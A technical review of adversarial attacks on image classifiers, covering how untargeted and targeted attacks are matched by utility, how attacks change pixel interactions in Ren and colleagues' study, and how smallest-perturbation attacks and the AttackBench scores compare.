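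Zhang and colleagues used the rise in the loss, which behaves more like κ than like the other definitions. If the network is confident and correct on the clean image, the loss starts near zero, barely changes until the image approaches the decision boundary, and then grows about one for one with the margin. Fixing the rise in the loss therefore nearly fixes the final margin. With cross-entropy, the interactions in the 2021 study also add up to this rise, so matching it would have given them the same total for every attack. However, matching it would have required a larger change in the logits on images where the correct class starts with a large lead, and more of those images might never have reached the required value.

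### Why match utility at all

Despite these problems, matching was probably better than running both attacks with the same settings, because the results depend strongly on attack strength. In a separate test, Ren and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on a standard ResNet-18. As the number of steps increased from 4 to 32, the change in the interactions that depend on nearly all the other regions rose from 0.23 to 0.61. If one type of attack had been stronger, its effect on interactions would have looked larger for that reason alone.

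Attacks with the same settings can differ in strength, and even in the size of their perturbations. In the test of whether a second attack could restore the image, every first attack used ε = 16/255 and 10 steps of 2/255. The resulting perturbations had an average l2 norm of 9.72 on the standard ResNet-18 and 18.69 on the adversarially trained one. Sign steps probably reverse direction more often on the standard network, so more of the movement cancels out.

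Matching each image separately also prevents a few images with very large logit changes from dominating an average. Because the two attacks share a target, any remaining difference between them is less likely to come from the choice of class. Holding the size of the effect equal makes sense when comparing how attacks with different goals achieve it.

Perturbations matched on attack utility may still differ in size. The 2020 transfer study controlled for size because larger perturbations tend to have larger interactions. Ren and colleagues don't report how large their matched perturbations were. No design can fix both size and utility without greatly restricting the attacks, but reporting whichever one varies would help readers judge how much it matters.

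### One measure for both goals

The mismatch between the two eights has a simple remedy, which is to use the targeted formula for both attacks. The researcher runs the untargeted attack once to find the class t that it reaches, then runs it again and stops when

[h_t(x') − h_y(x')] − [h_t(x) − h_y(x)] = 8

In the worked comparison, the untargeted attack had a margin change of 10. If the logits respond in proportion, shrinking its perturbation to 80% of its original size reduces the margin change to 8.

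| | True | Target | Other | Final margin | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, shrunk to 80% | 5.6 | 8.6 | 3 | 3 | 3.05 |
| Targeted | 8 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3.04 |

Both attacks now change the margin by 8 and leave the target 3 ahead. Cross-entropy also rises by almost the same amount, so the interactions sum to nearly equal totals. However, the untargeted attack lowered the true logit by 6.4 and raised the target's by 1.6, while the targeted attack lowered the true logit by 4 and raised the target's by 4. This difference would be worth measuring in a study of the two goals, but the original pair of formulas hides it by making it part of how the attacks are matched.

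If the untargeted attack ends in a different class on the second run, the fixed t is no longer the class it reaches. The 2020 definition avoids this by using the highest-scoring wrong class on each image, but it gives a smaller gain when the final class started behind another wrong class. Suppose the attack moves the logits from 12, 7 and 3 to 8, 7 and 10, with the true class listed first. The third class has gained 11 on the true one, but the margin of the highest-scoring wrong class has risen by only 7, from −5 to 2. The 2020 definition is better for tracking progress towards any error, and the fixed class is better for comparing two attacks that share a target.

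Both versions still depend on the scale of the logits. To compare networks, a researcher could divide the margin change by the true class's clean lead over t. A value of 1 means that the two classes tie, whatever the scale of the logits. In the earlier example, a margin change of 8 becomes 0.8 on the standard network and 2.0 on the adversarially trained one, which shows the difference in attack strength. Requiring 1.5 on both would take each image past the tie by half its original lead. The ratio becomes unstable when the clean lead is close to zero, because a tiny perturbation then counts as a very strong attack, so the researcher would have to exclude those images and report how many there were.

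## What the matched attacks showed about pixel interactions

Ren and colleagues concluded from their matched attacks that attacks mainly weaken the pixel interactions that depend on most of the rest of the image, and that adversarial training makes these interactions more robust. Their measurements support both conclusions for the networks they tested, but the first result may be partly due to how they measured interactions.

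### The order of an interaction

The players in the game were changes to pixels in the 2020 transfer study, but regions of the image itself in the 2021 study. Each region is either visible or masked, and masking replaces it with its average value over many images. The reward v(S) is log p_y when only the regions in S are visible.

How two regions work together can depend on what else the network sees. If S is a set of other visible regions, the joint effect of regions i and j is

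Δv(i, j, S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

The interaction of order m is the average of this effect over all contexts S that contain exactly m regions. For example, a beak and an eye have a strong low-order interaction if together they suggest a bird without the rest of the image, while two patches of feathers have a strong high-order interaction if they help only once the bird's whole outline is visible.

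Let I^(m) be the average order-m interaction over all pairs, and let Ω be the full set of n regions. In terms of these averages, Ren and colleagues' decomposition of the output is

v(Ω) = v(∅) + Σ_i [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ_{m=0}^{n−2} (n − 1 − m) · I^(m)

Subtracting the attacked image's sum from the clean image's sum splits the attack's effect in the same way. The term v(∅) cancels because masking every region gives the same image in both cases. Ren and colleagues ignore the single-region effects, which they expect to be small.

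An image with three regions might score 2 if only regions 1 and 2 are visible, 5 if all three are, and 0 otherwise. If an attack makes region 3 useless, all three regions together score only 2.

| | Weight | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average interaction, order 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average interaction, order 1 | 1 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum (the full score) | – | 5 | 2 |

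The score falls by 3, entirely at order 1. Without any context, regions 1 and 2 interact as strongly as before.

### Sampling pairs and contexts

The six ImageNet designs were ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. Ren and colleagues also tested PointNet++, which classifies three-dimensional shapes.

They divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid, as in the 2020 transfer study, so n = 256. This still leaves 32,640 pairs of regions, each with about 10^75 possible contexts at the middle order, so they sampled 200 pairs, and 100 contexts for each pair at each order. Each joint effect takes four evaluations of the network, so a single order takes 80,000 evaluations per image.

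In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) checked these sample sizes for a related quantity, the average size of the interactions regardless of sign. Their estimates differed by less than 5% when they redrew the contexts and by less than 10% when they redrew the pairs. Sampling noise is therefore probably too small to explain large differences between orders.

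### Which orders changed

In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction of order 0.95n fell from 0.01 on clean images to −0.059 on attacked ones. At this order, the input includes about 243 of the 254 regions outside the pair. Interactions of order below 0.5n fell only a little.

To compare networks, Ren and colleagues divided the absolute change at each order by the sum of the absolute changes at 11 orders. Order 0.95n accounted for 0.383 of the total in the standard ResNet-18 and 0.160 in the adversarially trained one. These are shares of the change in the interactions, not of the fall in log p_y. The decomposition gives order 0.1n a weight of about 229 and order 0.95n a weight of about 12, so a change at a high order affects the output much less than an equal change at a low order. The table gives six of the 11 orders, with and without these weights.

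| Order | Weight | Standard | Adversarially trained | Standard, weighted | Adversarially trained, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 229 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.3n | 178 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.5n | 127 | 2.1% | 9.5% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.7n | 76 | 6.6% | 10.0% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.9n | 25 | 21.9% | 14.4% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.95n | 12 | 38.3% | 16.0% | 12% | 2% |

After weighting, order 0.95n no longer stands out in the standard network. With a correction for the closer spacing of the measured orders at the top of the range, orders above 0.5n account for about three quarters of the weighted change in the standard network and about half in the adversarially trained one. Ren and colleagues' own weighted plots also suggest that attacks on standard networks worked mainly through high orders, while low and middle orders mattered more on adversarially trained ones. The claim that attacks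 mainly affect high-order interactions is therefore reasonable for standard networks, but for adversarially trained ones it holds only before weighting.

The absolute sizes are harder to accept. If the standard ResNet-18's interactions fell by 0.069 at order 0.95n and in proportion to their shares at the other orders, the total fall in log p_y would be about 120 under the decomposition. With an untargeted utility of 8, some wrong logit would have to rise by more than 100 to cause this, unless the single-region effects cancelled nearly all of the fall.

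More likely, the sampled pairs interacted much more than average. Deng and colleagues, who took their sampling method from the same earlier paper, sampled only pairs of nearby regions, because neighbours usually interact more strongly. Ren and colleagues say only that they drew pairs at random. If they also sampled only neighbours, their results describe only nearby regions, and the pattern across orders could differ for distant ones.

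### The target class

The attacks had the opposite effect on the target class. When Ren and colleagues measured interactions using log p_t instead of log p_y, the attacks significantly increased high-order interactions. For untargeted attacks, t was the class that the attack reached. High-order interactions also usually rose when they used the combined score of all the wrong classes, log Σ_{k≠y} exp(h_k).

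The attacks thus both damaged the evidence for the true class and created combinations of regions that supported another answer. The second finding is not fully independent of the first, because probabilities sum to 1 and any attack that lowers p_y must raise the probability of something else. The new information is that the rise, like the fall, was concentrated at high orders.

Setting masked regions to zero instead of their average value didn't change the main result. High-order interactions also changed most in a ResNet-50 trained with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to images. As in the adversarially trained networks, low-order interactions accounted for more of the effect on the network's output.

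Ren and colleagues matched untargeted and targeted attacks by utility, but they used the results to compare interaction orders and networks. None of the study's tables compares the two types of attack.

### Stronger attacks change more

Orders can be compared within a single attack without matching, because every order faces the same perturbation. Ren and colleagues' test with 4 to 32 PGD steps on a standard ResNet-18 shows that comparisons between networks do need matching. The table gives the fall in the average interaction at four of the five orders they measured, and its last column gives order 0.95n's share of the total for all five.

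| Steps | 0.7n | 0.8n | 0.9n | 0.95n | Share of 0.95n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0518 | 0.0990 | 0.1944 | 0.2274 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.0789 | 0.1741 | 0.3118 | 0.3632 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.1113 | 0.2565 | 0.4157 | 0.4657 | 29% |
| 32 | 0.1512 | 0.3338 | 0.5480 | 0.6085 | 29% |

At order 0.95n, the correlation between the number of steps and the change was 0.96. Four points are too few to establish a linear relationship, and each doubling of the steps added a roughly similar amount, between 0.10 and 0.14. Ren and colleagues give no ε or step size for this test. If the attack started from the clean image, more steps would also have allowed larger perturbations, so the test may mix the effects of attack strength and perturbation size.

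For the same network, the interactions of order 0.95n look 2.7 times as sensitive in the 32-step row as in the 4-step row. Attacking a standard network and an adversarially trained one with identical settings could produce a similar false difference between them.

The shares are much less sensitive to attack strength than the absolute changes are. The absolute change at order 0.95n nearly tripled, but its share of the five orders fell by only three percentage points. In the matched attacks, that share was 42% on the standard ResNet-18 and 25% on the adversarially trained one. Even if the matching was imperfect, unequal strength alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the networks.

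The sizes of the changes in the two experiments are hard to reconcile. Even the 4-step attack changed the order-0.95n interaction by more than three times the 0.069 found under matched attacks. Either the 4-step attack's utility was already far above 8, or the two experiments used different samples.

### What a utility of 8 leaves open

The worked comparison of the two eights showed that attacks with the same utility can change log p_y by different amounts. A formula gives the size of the gap. Write LSE(h) for log Σ_k exp(h_k), which is usually close to the highest logit. Then log p_y = h_y − LSE(h), and for an untargeted attack with utility U the total fall in log p_y is

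U + LSE(h(x')) − LSE(h(x))

For a targeted attack, the total is smaller than this by the rise in the target's logit.

In that comparison, the untargeted attack moved the logits from 12, 7 and 3 to 4, 9 and 3. The true logit fell by 8, but log p_y fell by only 5.0 because LSE also fell, from 12.01 to 9.01. The table compares this attack with two others that lower the true logit by the same amount. The log-odds are log(p_y / (1 − p_y)).

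| Attacked logits | Utility | Fall in log p_y | Fall in log-odds | Rise in the second class's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 4, 9, 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 4, 15, 3 | 8 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 16 |

The interactions and single-region effects must add up to 1.4 in the first row and 11.0 in the last, so the total being decomposed can differ almost eightfold between two attacks matched at 8. Attacks on standard networks will tend to have the larger total if they raise wrong logits more, as the group's study of pixel groups suggests. Absolute changes in interactions would then look larger on standard networks for this reason alone. Using shares avoids most of this problem, as it does with attack strength.

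Using log-odds as the reward would bring the two measures much closer together. The log-odds equal the true logit minus the log-sum-exp of the wrong logits, so when one wrong class dominates, the drop in log-odds nearly equals the rise in that class's margin over the true class. If both goals also used a margin-based utility, matched attacks would have nearly equal totals. Deng and colleagues used log-odds to measure interaction strength.

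### Why high orders might be more sensitive

Ren and colleagues offer a partial proof that high-order interactions should be more sensitive to attacks. They prove that if the reward is the network's uncertainty about the class, measured as entropy, an order-m interaction corresponds to the information that two regions share about the class, given m other regions. They then argue informally that attacks should disrupt higher-order interactions more, because more of those other regions are perturbed. The theorem uses entropy as the reward, whereas the experiments used log p_y.

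Masking may be a simpler explanation. At order 0.1n, the input keeps about 28 of the 256 regions, including the pair, and average values replace the rest. This removes about nine tenths of the perturbation, which PGD optimised for the complete image. At order 0.95n, nearly all of the perturbation remains. Low-order interactions would therefore probably change less under almost any attack spread over the whole image. Masking can't explain why the two ResNet-18 networks differ, because it removes the same amount from both.

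For that difference, Ren and colleagues propose that adversarial training teaches a network low-order interactions that point consistently to one class. They measure consistency with a ratio, averaged over pairs and images:

D^(m) = |average of Δv(i, j, S)| / average of |Δv(i, j, S)|

Both averages run over contexts S of size m. If two regions have joint effects of 1, 2 and 3 in three contexts, the ratio is 1. If the effects are 2, −1 and −1, they cancel and the ratio is 0.

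The ratio was higher in adversarially trained networks, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues argue that large-scale features are built from small ones, so an attacker can't easily assemble a bicycle from parts that the network firmly associates with a peacock. The attacker then has to change the small features too, which would explain the larger share of low orders. This is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the two properties occur together. A stronger test would directly change the consistency of a network's interactions and then attack the network.

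### Other experiments, other rules

Only the main measurement uses a matched utility. In the pixel-removal experiment, Ren and colleagues instead stopped each attack at its first success, then replaced random pixels with the average of the surrounding ones. They had proved that dropping a share α of the n variables removes all interactions of order above (1 − α)n − 2, so the network should recover if high-order interactions cause the error. For a standard ResNet-18, replacing 20% of the pixels restored the right answer on 35.55% of the images, while masking one large square covering 25% of the image restored it on 7.12%. For the adversarially trained version, the figures were 33.78% and 23.92%.

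The experiment is consistent with the explanation but doesn't rule out others. An attack that stops at its first success leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a small disturbance may be enough to move it back. Local averaging also blurs the perturbation, which could undo an attack regardless of the order of the interactions.

The restoration experiment ran a second PGD attack from each adversarial example, with the same settings as the first but aimed at the true class. On the standard ResNet-18, the second attack increased the image's average l2 distance from the original from 9.72 to 13.57. On the adversarially trained one, it reduced the distance from 18.69 to 11.45. Ren and colleagues attribute the reduction to the greater role of low-order interactions, which they consider easier to reverse. But with equal settings, the first attack had moved the image almost twice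 as far on the adversarially trained network, so the second had more distance to recover. Attacks of equal length or equal utility would have made a fairer test.

### Networks trained to favour certain orders

If high-order interactions are the weak point, a network that relies on them should be easier to attack. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests this on two tabular datasets, one on census incomes and one on television commercials. The networks have five or eight layers and classify records with 12 or 10 variables.

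To control the orders, they show a network two nested sets of variables, S_1 ⊂ S_2, which contain shares r_1 and r_2 of all the variables. They then compute

v(S_2) − (r_2/r_1) · v(S_1)

On average, this difference contains no interactions above order r_2·n − 2 and gives most weight to orders near r_1·n. One added training loss rewards the network for classifying correctly from the difference alone, which strengthens interactions in the chosen range. A second loss weakens them by rewarding uncertain predictions from the difference.

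Deng and colleagues attacked all the networks using untargeted l-infinity PGD with a step size of 0.01. They fixed ε at 0.6 with 100 steps for the census data, and at 0.2 with 50 steps for the commercials data. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Interactions favoured | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
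| None (ordinary training) | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Middle-order | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High-order | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

The ranking is the same in all four columns. Compared with ordinary training, favouring high orders lowered accuracy under attack by 31 to 37 points on the census data and by about five on the commercials, while favouring low orders raised it by three to five. Deng and colleagues report that the networks had similar accuracy on clean data, so the gaps probably don't come from some networks being worse classifiers overall.

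This supports the 2021 finding, but only indirectly. Deng and colleagues fixed the budget and measured accuracy. They didn't match the attacks' utility or measure how the interactions changed under attack. The added losses may also have changed other properties that affect robustness, such as how steeply the output responds to each variable. With at most 12 variables, "high-order" means a context of several variables, whereas the image experiments used 243 regions.

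All 16 accuracies in the table had already appeared in Deng and colleagues' 2021 paper. The 2021 paper describes producing the low-order networks by both strengthening low orders and weakening high ones, but the 2025 paper describes only the weakening, so it's unclear exactly which training settings produced the figures.

The 2021 paper repeated the image measurement on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet and again found that attacks mainly changed high-order interactions. Quanshi Zhang is a corresponding author of all three papers, so this repetition is not an independent test. Deng and colleagues add that an interaction's order doesn't fully determine its robustness, because adversarial training can also make interactions more robust.

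## Smallest-perturbation attacks: equal success, size as the result

Ren and colleagues fixed how far each attack moved the logits and let the perturbation size vary. A simpler rule is to require only that every attack succeed, and then to measure how large a perturbation each image needs. Carlini and Wagner's original attack did this for one target class at a time.

### One number per image

For an image x with true class y, let ε*(x) be the smallest ε whose box contains an image that the network misclassifies, counting a tie as an error. If the network already misclassifies x, then ε*(x) = 0. Larger boxes contain all the smaller ones, so an error that is within reach at one budget stays within reach at every larger budget. The network therefore resists every possible attack on x at budget ε exactly when ε*(x) is above ε, which gives

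robust accuracy at ε = share of images with ε*(x) > ε

Knowing ε* for each image gives robust accuracy at every budget, whereas a PGD run at 8/255 estimates it only for that budget. The median of ε* is the budget at which robust accuracy has fallen to 50%. Carlini and colleagues list two common definitions of robustness: the average or median smallest distance, and the worst loss within a fixed budget.

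An attack finds a successful perturbation of size d(x), which can be larger than ε*(x) but never smaller. So a curve drawn from these sizes is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as with PGD.

The targeted version, ε*_t(x), is the smallest budget whose box contains an image that the network assigns to class t. Any wrong class counts as an untargeted success, so

ε*(x) = min over t ≠ y of ε*_t(x)

Here are five images from a hypothetical four-class problem, all with true class 1. Sizes are in levels out of 255.

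| Image | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| C | 11 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| E | 15 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Median | 9 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Share above 8 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 40% |

The untargeted median is 6, although no single target has a median below 9, because the easiest target differs from image to image. Computing the untargeted result from targeted runs therefore requires taking the minimum across targets for each image before taking the median. Using the lowest of the three targeted medians instead would overstate the network's robustness by 50%.

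### Following the decision boundary

PGD starts at or near the clean image and searches for a misclassified one. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves towards the clean one. In the paper's experiments, the starting point was the nearest other image, by l2 distance, that the network assigned to a wrong class, or to the target class for a targeted attack. A binary search of at most 10 steps between the two images finds a point on the decision boundary, and the attack then follows the boundary to reduce the distance to the clean image.

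At the current point x', let c be the true class's lead, h_y − h_t, and let b be the gradient of this lead with respect to the pixels. In the untargeted attack, t is whichever wrong class is currently strongest. The next step δ is the one that makes the distance from x' + δ to x as small as possible under three conditions:

- every pixel stays between 0 and 1
- the squared l2 length of δ is at most r
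- b·δ = −c, so that a linear approximation puts the new point on the boundary

The paper omits the minus sign from the last condition, and the condition as printed would double the lead instead of removing it. The limit r keeps the step short enough for the linear approximation to hold, and it's the only setting that needs tuning. The attack takes no ε because it minimises the distance directly.

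In the two-pixel example from the discussion of MultiTargeted, the clean image is (0.50, 0.50), and the classifier predicts class 3 wherever 40x_1 + 50x_2 is below 37, at least in this part of the image space. Suppose the attack uses r = 0.0041 and starts from (0.50, 0.00), where the classifier predicts class 3.

| | Pixels | Largest change from the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | (0.50, 0.00) | 0.50 |
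| After the binary search | (0.50, 0.34) | 0.16 |
| Step 1 | (0.45, 0.38) | 0.12 |
| Step 2 | (0.41, 0.41) | 0.089 |

Each step slightly reduces the change to pixel 1 and increases the change to pixel 2, until the two changes are equal. The final size, 0.089, is ε* for this image. Untargeted PGD failed here at ε = 0.10 because it moved toward class 2.

The result depends on the starting point, though. From an all-white image, which belongs to class 2, the binary search ends at (0.65, 0.65). That is the nearest point on class 2's boundary, so the attack would stay there and return a perturbation size of 0.15. Following the boundary avoids some of PGD's failures, but an untargeted run can still settle on the wrong class.

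### Six networks and two goals

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with PGD on 1,000 images per network. They ran every attack five times on each image with a range of settings, up to 96 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so that poor tuning wouldn't decide the result. For the l-infinity tests, they chose ε separately for each network and goal, aiming for about 50% accuracy under the best attack, where differences between attacks are easiest to see.

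In the table, "PGD" is the better of ordinary PGD and PGD with the Adam update rule. The figures are accuracy under attack. For the targeted runs, this presumably means the share of images that the model never classified as the target.

| Network | Untargeted ε | PGD | Boundary | Targeted ε | PGD | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry | 0.33 | 53.4% | 49.1% | 0.35 | 59.8% | 56.0% |
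| MNIST, provable defence | 0.15 | 72.5% | 69.5% | 0.20 | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| MNIST, distilled | 0.10 | 31.3% | 31.2% | 0.15 | 52.3% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.06 | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0.0006 | 50.2% | 37.0% | 0.002 | 44.1% | 37.0% |

The boundary attack did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the exception, targeted attacks on the logit-pairing network, the difference was three images, and the budget was so large that almost every attack succeeded. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 network, the boundary attack's untargeted gain was only one image.

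The tuning was thorough but didn't cover the attack objective. PGD used cross-entropy throughout, while the boundary attack uses a difference of logits, an objective that usually makes PGD stronger too. Part of the gain may therefore come from the objective rather than from following the boundary. Running PGD on the difference of logits would have separated the two effects.

In the ResNet-50 row, the targeted and untargeted boundary attacks were equally successful, both leaving exactly 37.0%, but the targeted attack needed 3.3 times the budget. Targeted perturbations also had a larger median l2 size on all six networks. They were 1.4 to 1.9 times as large as untargeted ones on the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and 3.1 and 5.7 times as large on the two ImageNet networks. The gap is probably larger on ImageNet because it has many closely related classes.

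Some of these perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file. On the ResNet-50, 63% of images had an untargeted perturbation of at most 0.0006, or 0.15 of an 8-bit level. If the clean pixel values are whole levels, saving such an image rounds every pixel back to its original value, so the attack works only if the network receives the unrounded values.

### The ranking depends on what "equal steps" means

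How researchers scale each step can also distort a size comparison. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, starting from 1,000 ImageNet images, and counted the steps until the prediction changed. They tried four update directions: the gradient of cross-entropy, the sign of that gradient, the gradient of the target's logit, and the gradient of a combination of the logits for the target and the next most likely class, as in Carlini and Wagner's margin.

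The first experiment multiplied every direction by the same constant, 0.0005. The second rescaled each step so that its absolute pixel changes added up to 5.

| Update direction | Steps needed, equal multiplier | Steps needed, equal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Its sign | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit | 134 | 80 |
| Target and next class | 126 | 95 |

When the step sizes were made equal, taking the sign of the gradient went from the fastest method to the slowest. It had looked fast because the sign turns even a tiny gradient value into a full-sized change, which made its steps much larger than those of the other methods. Plain cross-entropy was now fastest and also needed the smallest total l2 perturbation.

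The results in the first column may not come from exactly the settings printed for the first experiment. An image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a sign step with a multiplier of 0.0005 would change them by 75 in total, 15 times as much as in the second experiment. Yet the sign attack needed only 31% fewer steps.

The second column depends on how one measures a step, so it doesn't show that the sign is a poor choice for PGD, either. Suppose two pixels have gradient values of 3 and 1.

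| What is equal | Gradient step | Gain | Sign step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change of 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Largest change of 1 | (1, 0.33) | 3.33 | (1, 1) | 4 |

To a first approximation, a step along the gradient gains at least as much as a sign step with the same total change, because it changes the most important pixels more. If the largest change to any pixel is held equal instead, the sign step is the best possible. Ozbulak and colleagues note that the sign attack produced much smaller perturbations by l-infinity distance, so their ranking could well reverse under an l-infinity budget.

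They also ran the attacks for 250 steps, well past the first success, and tracked the logits. With cross-entropy, the gradient faded once the network was confident in the target, and the target's logit stopped rising, even with sign steps. The logit-based directions could raise it further. In this test, cross-entropy therefore reached the target class fastest but was poor at moving far into it.

### Scoring attacks against the best known result

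AttackBench (Cinà et al., 2025) ranks attacks by perturbation size. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack gets a total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Once an attack reaches the limit, a wrapper around the network returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can't improve. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, because some implementations return only the last one.

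PGD needs a fixed ε, so Cinà and colleagues run it at 10 budgets per image. They start at one level (1/255), double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success until they have both a failure and a success, and then bisect. If the attack succeeds at any budget of 5.3 levels or more, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125 levels, and returns 5.3125. The drawback is that the 10 runs have to share the 2,000 passes.

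The score compares each attack with the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for the same image, d_best(x). Let ε_0 be the largest of these best sizes. Cinà and colleagues define the score through areas under robust-accuracy curves, which works out to

score = Σ max(0, ε_0 − d(x)) / Σ (ε_0 − d_best(x))

with both sums over the images that the network classifies correctly. For the five images in the four-class example, suppose the best known sizes are 3, 5, 10, 6 and 9, and an attack finds 4, 5, 12, 6 and 10. Its score is 15/17, or 88%.

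This measure uses the whole range of budgets and doesn't reward an attack for doing well at one conventional ε, but it is sensitive to outliers. Adding a sixth image for which both the best known size and the attack's size are 100 raises the score to 463/467, or 99%, although the attack did no better on the first five. Attacks with similar scores near the top of the ranking can therefore differ noticeably in the sizes they find. The "best known" size is also only the smallest found by the attacks in the collection.

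These are the average scores of the five leading l-infinity attacks on each dataset.

| Rank | CIFAR-10 | Score | ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, targeted runs | 97.6% | Auto-PGD, targeted runs | 99.2% |
| 2 | Auto-PGD | 97.5% | PDPGD | 98.2% |
| 3 | Basic Iterative Method | 94.6% | FMN | 98.2% |
| 4 | PGD | 93.2% | Basic Iterative Method | 98.0% |
| 5 | PDPGD | 90.8% | Auto-PGD | 97.0% |

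PDPGD and FMN search for the smallest perturbation directly, while the others need the search over budgets. On CIFAR-10, the top four attacks were all designed for a fixed budget. All the runs have an untargeted goal, but the winner on both datasets tries several targets and keeps the best result. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the minimum over targets, which suggests this approach should do well. The winner's lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.1 points, and ordinary Auto-PGD beat it on two of the five networks.

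Brendel and colleagues' attack came last on CIFAR-10 with a score of 32%, but that score is a poor measure of the method. On one network, the attack succeeded on 92% of images and scored 90.7%. On the other four, it averaged between 0 and 23 backward passes per image, so it can hardly have followed the decision boundary at all. Cinà and colleagues used each library's default settings, and the attack probably failed to find a misclassified starting image, whereas Brendel and colleagues had supplied a real image to start from.

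Implementation mattered in other cases too. On ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97.0%, while the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the library used the DLR loss and the original used cross-entropy. That difference seems too small to explain a 58-point gap, since the same two versions scored within seven points of each other on every CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet gap is also far larger than the gaps between the leading attacks.

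### An attack that stops at the boundary

Holding success equal avoids several problems with matched utility. Every image gets the budget it needs, and no image drops out for failing to reach a required logit change. Rescaling the logits also doesn't change ε*.

The search for ε* can still go wrong. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), Croce and Hein argue that FAB, the smallest-perturbation attack in AutoAttack, resists misleading gradients because it is unaffected by scale and has no step size to set. But on the k-winners-take-all network, one version of FAB eventually fooled the network on 99.9% of images and still scored only 0.6% in AttackBench, because its perturbations were much larger than the smallest known ones. Auto-PGD scored up to 95.8% on the same network.

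The main drawback of smallest-perturbation attacks for studying what an attack does inside a network is that they end at ε*, where the true class and a wrong class are tied. The wrong class's margin has then risen by exactly the lead that the true class had over it on the clean image, so the utility is 1 for an image with a lead of 1 and 10 for an image with a lead of 10. If only those two classes have much probability, the true class ends at 50% on every image, and cross-entropy has risen by at most 0.69. In the worked comparison of the two utilities of 8, cross-entropy rose by 3.04 and 5.00. Ren and colleagues divide this rise, apart from the effects of single regions, into interactions, so smallest perturbations would have left them very little to divide.

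A researcher who needs strongly misclassified images can look for the smallest perturbation that puts a wrong class's logit ahead by a fixed margin κ, as Carlini and Wagner did. Each image still has its own budget, but the result again depends on the scale of the logits.
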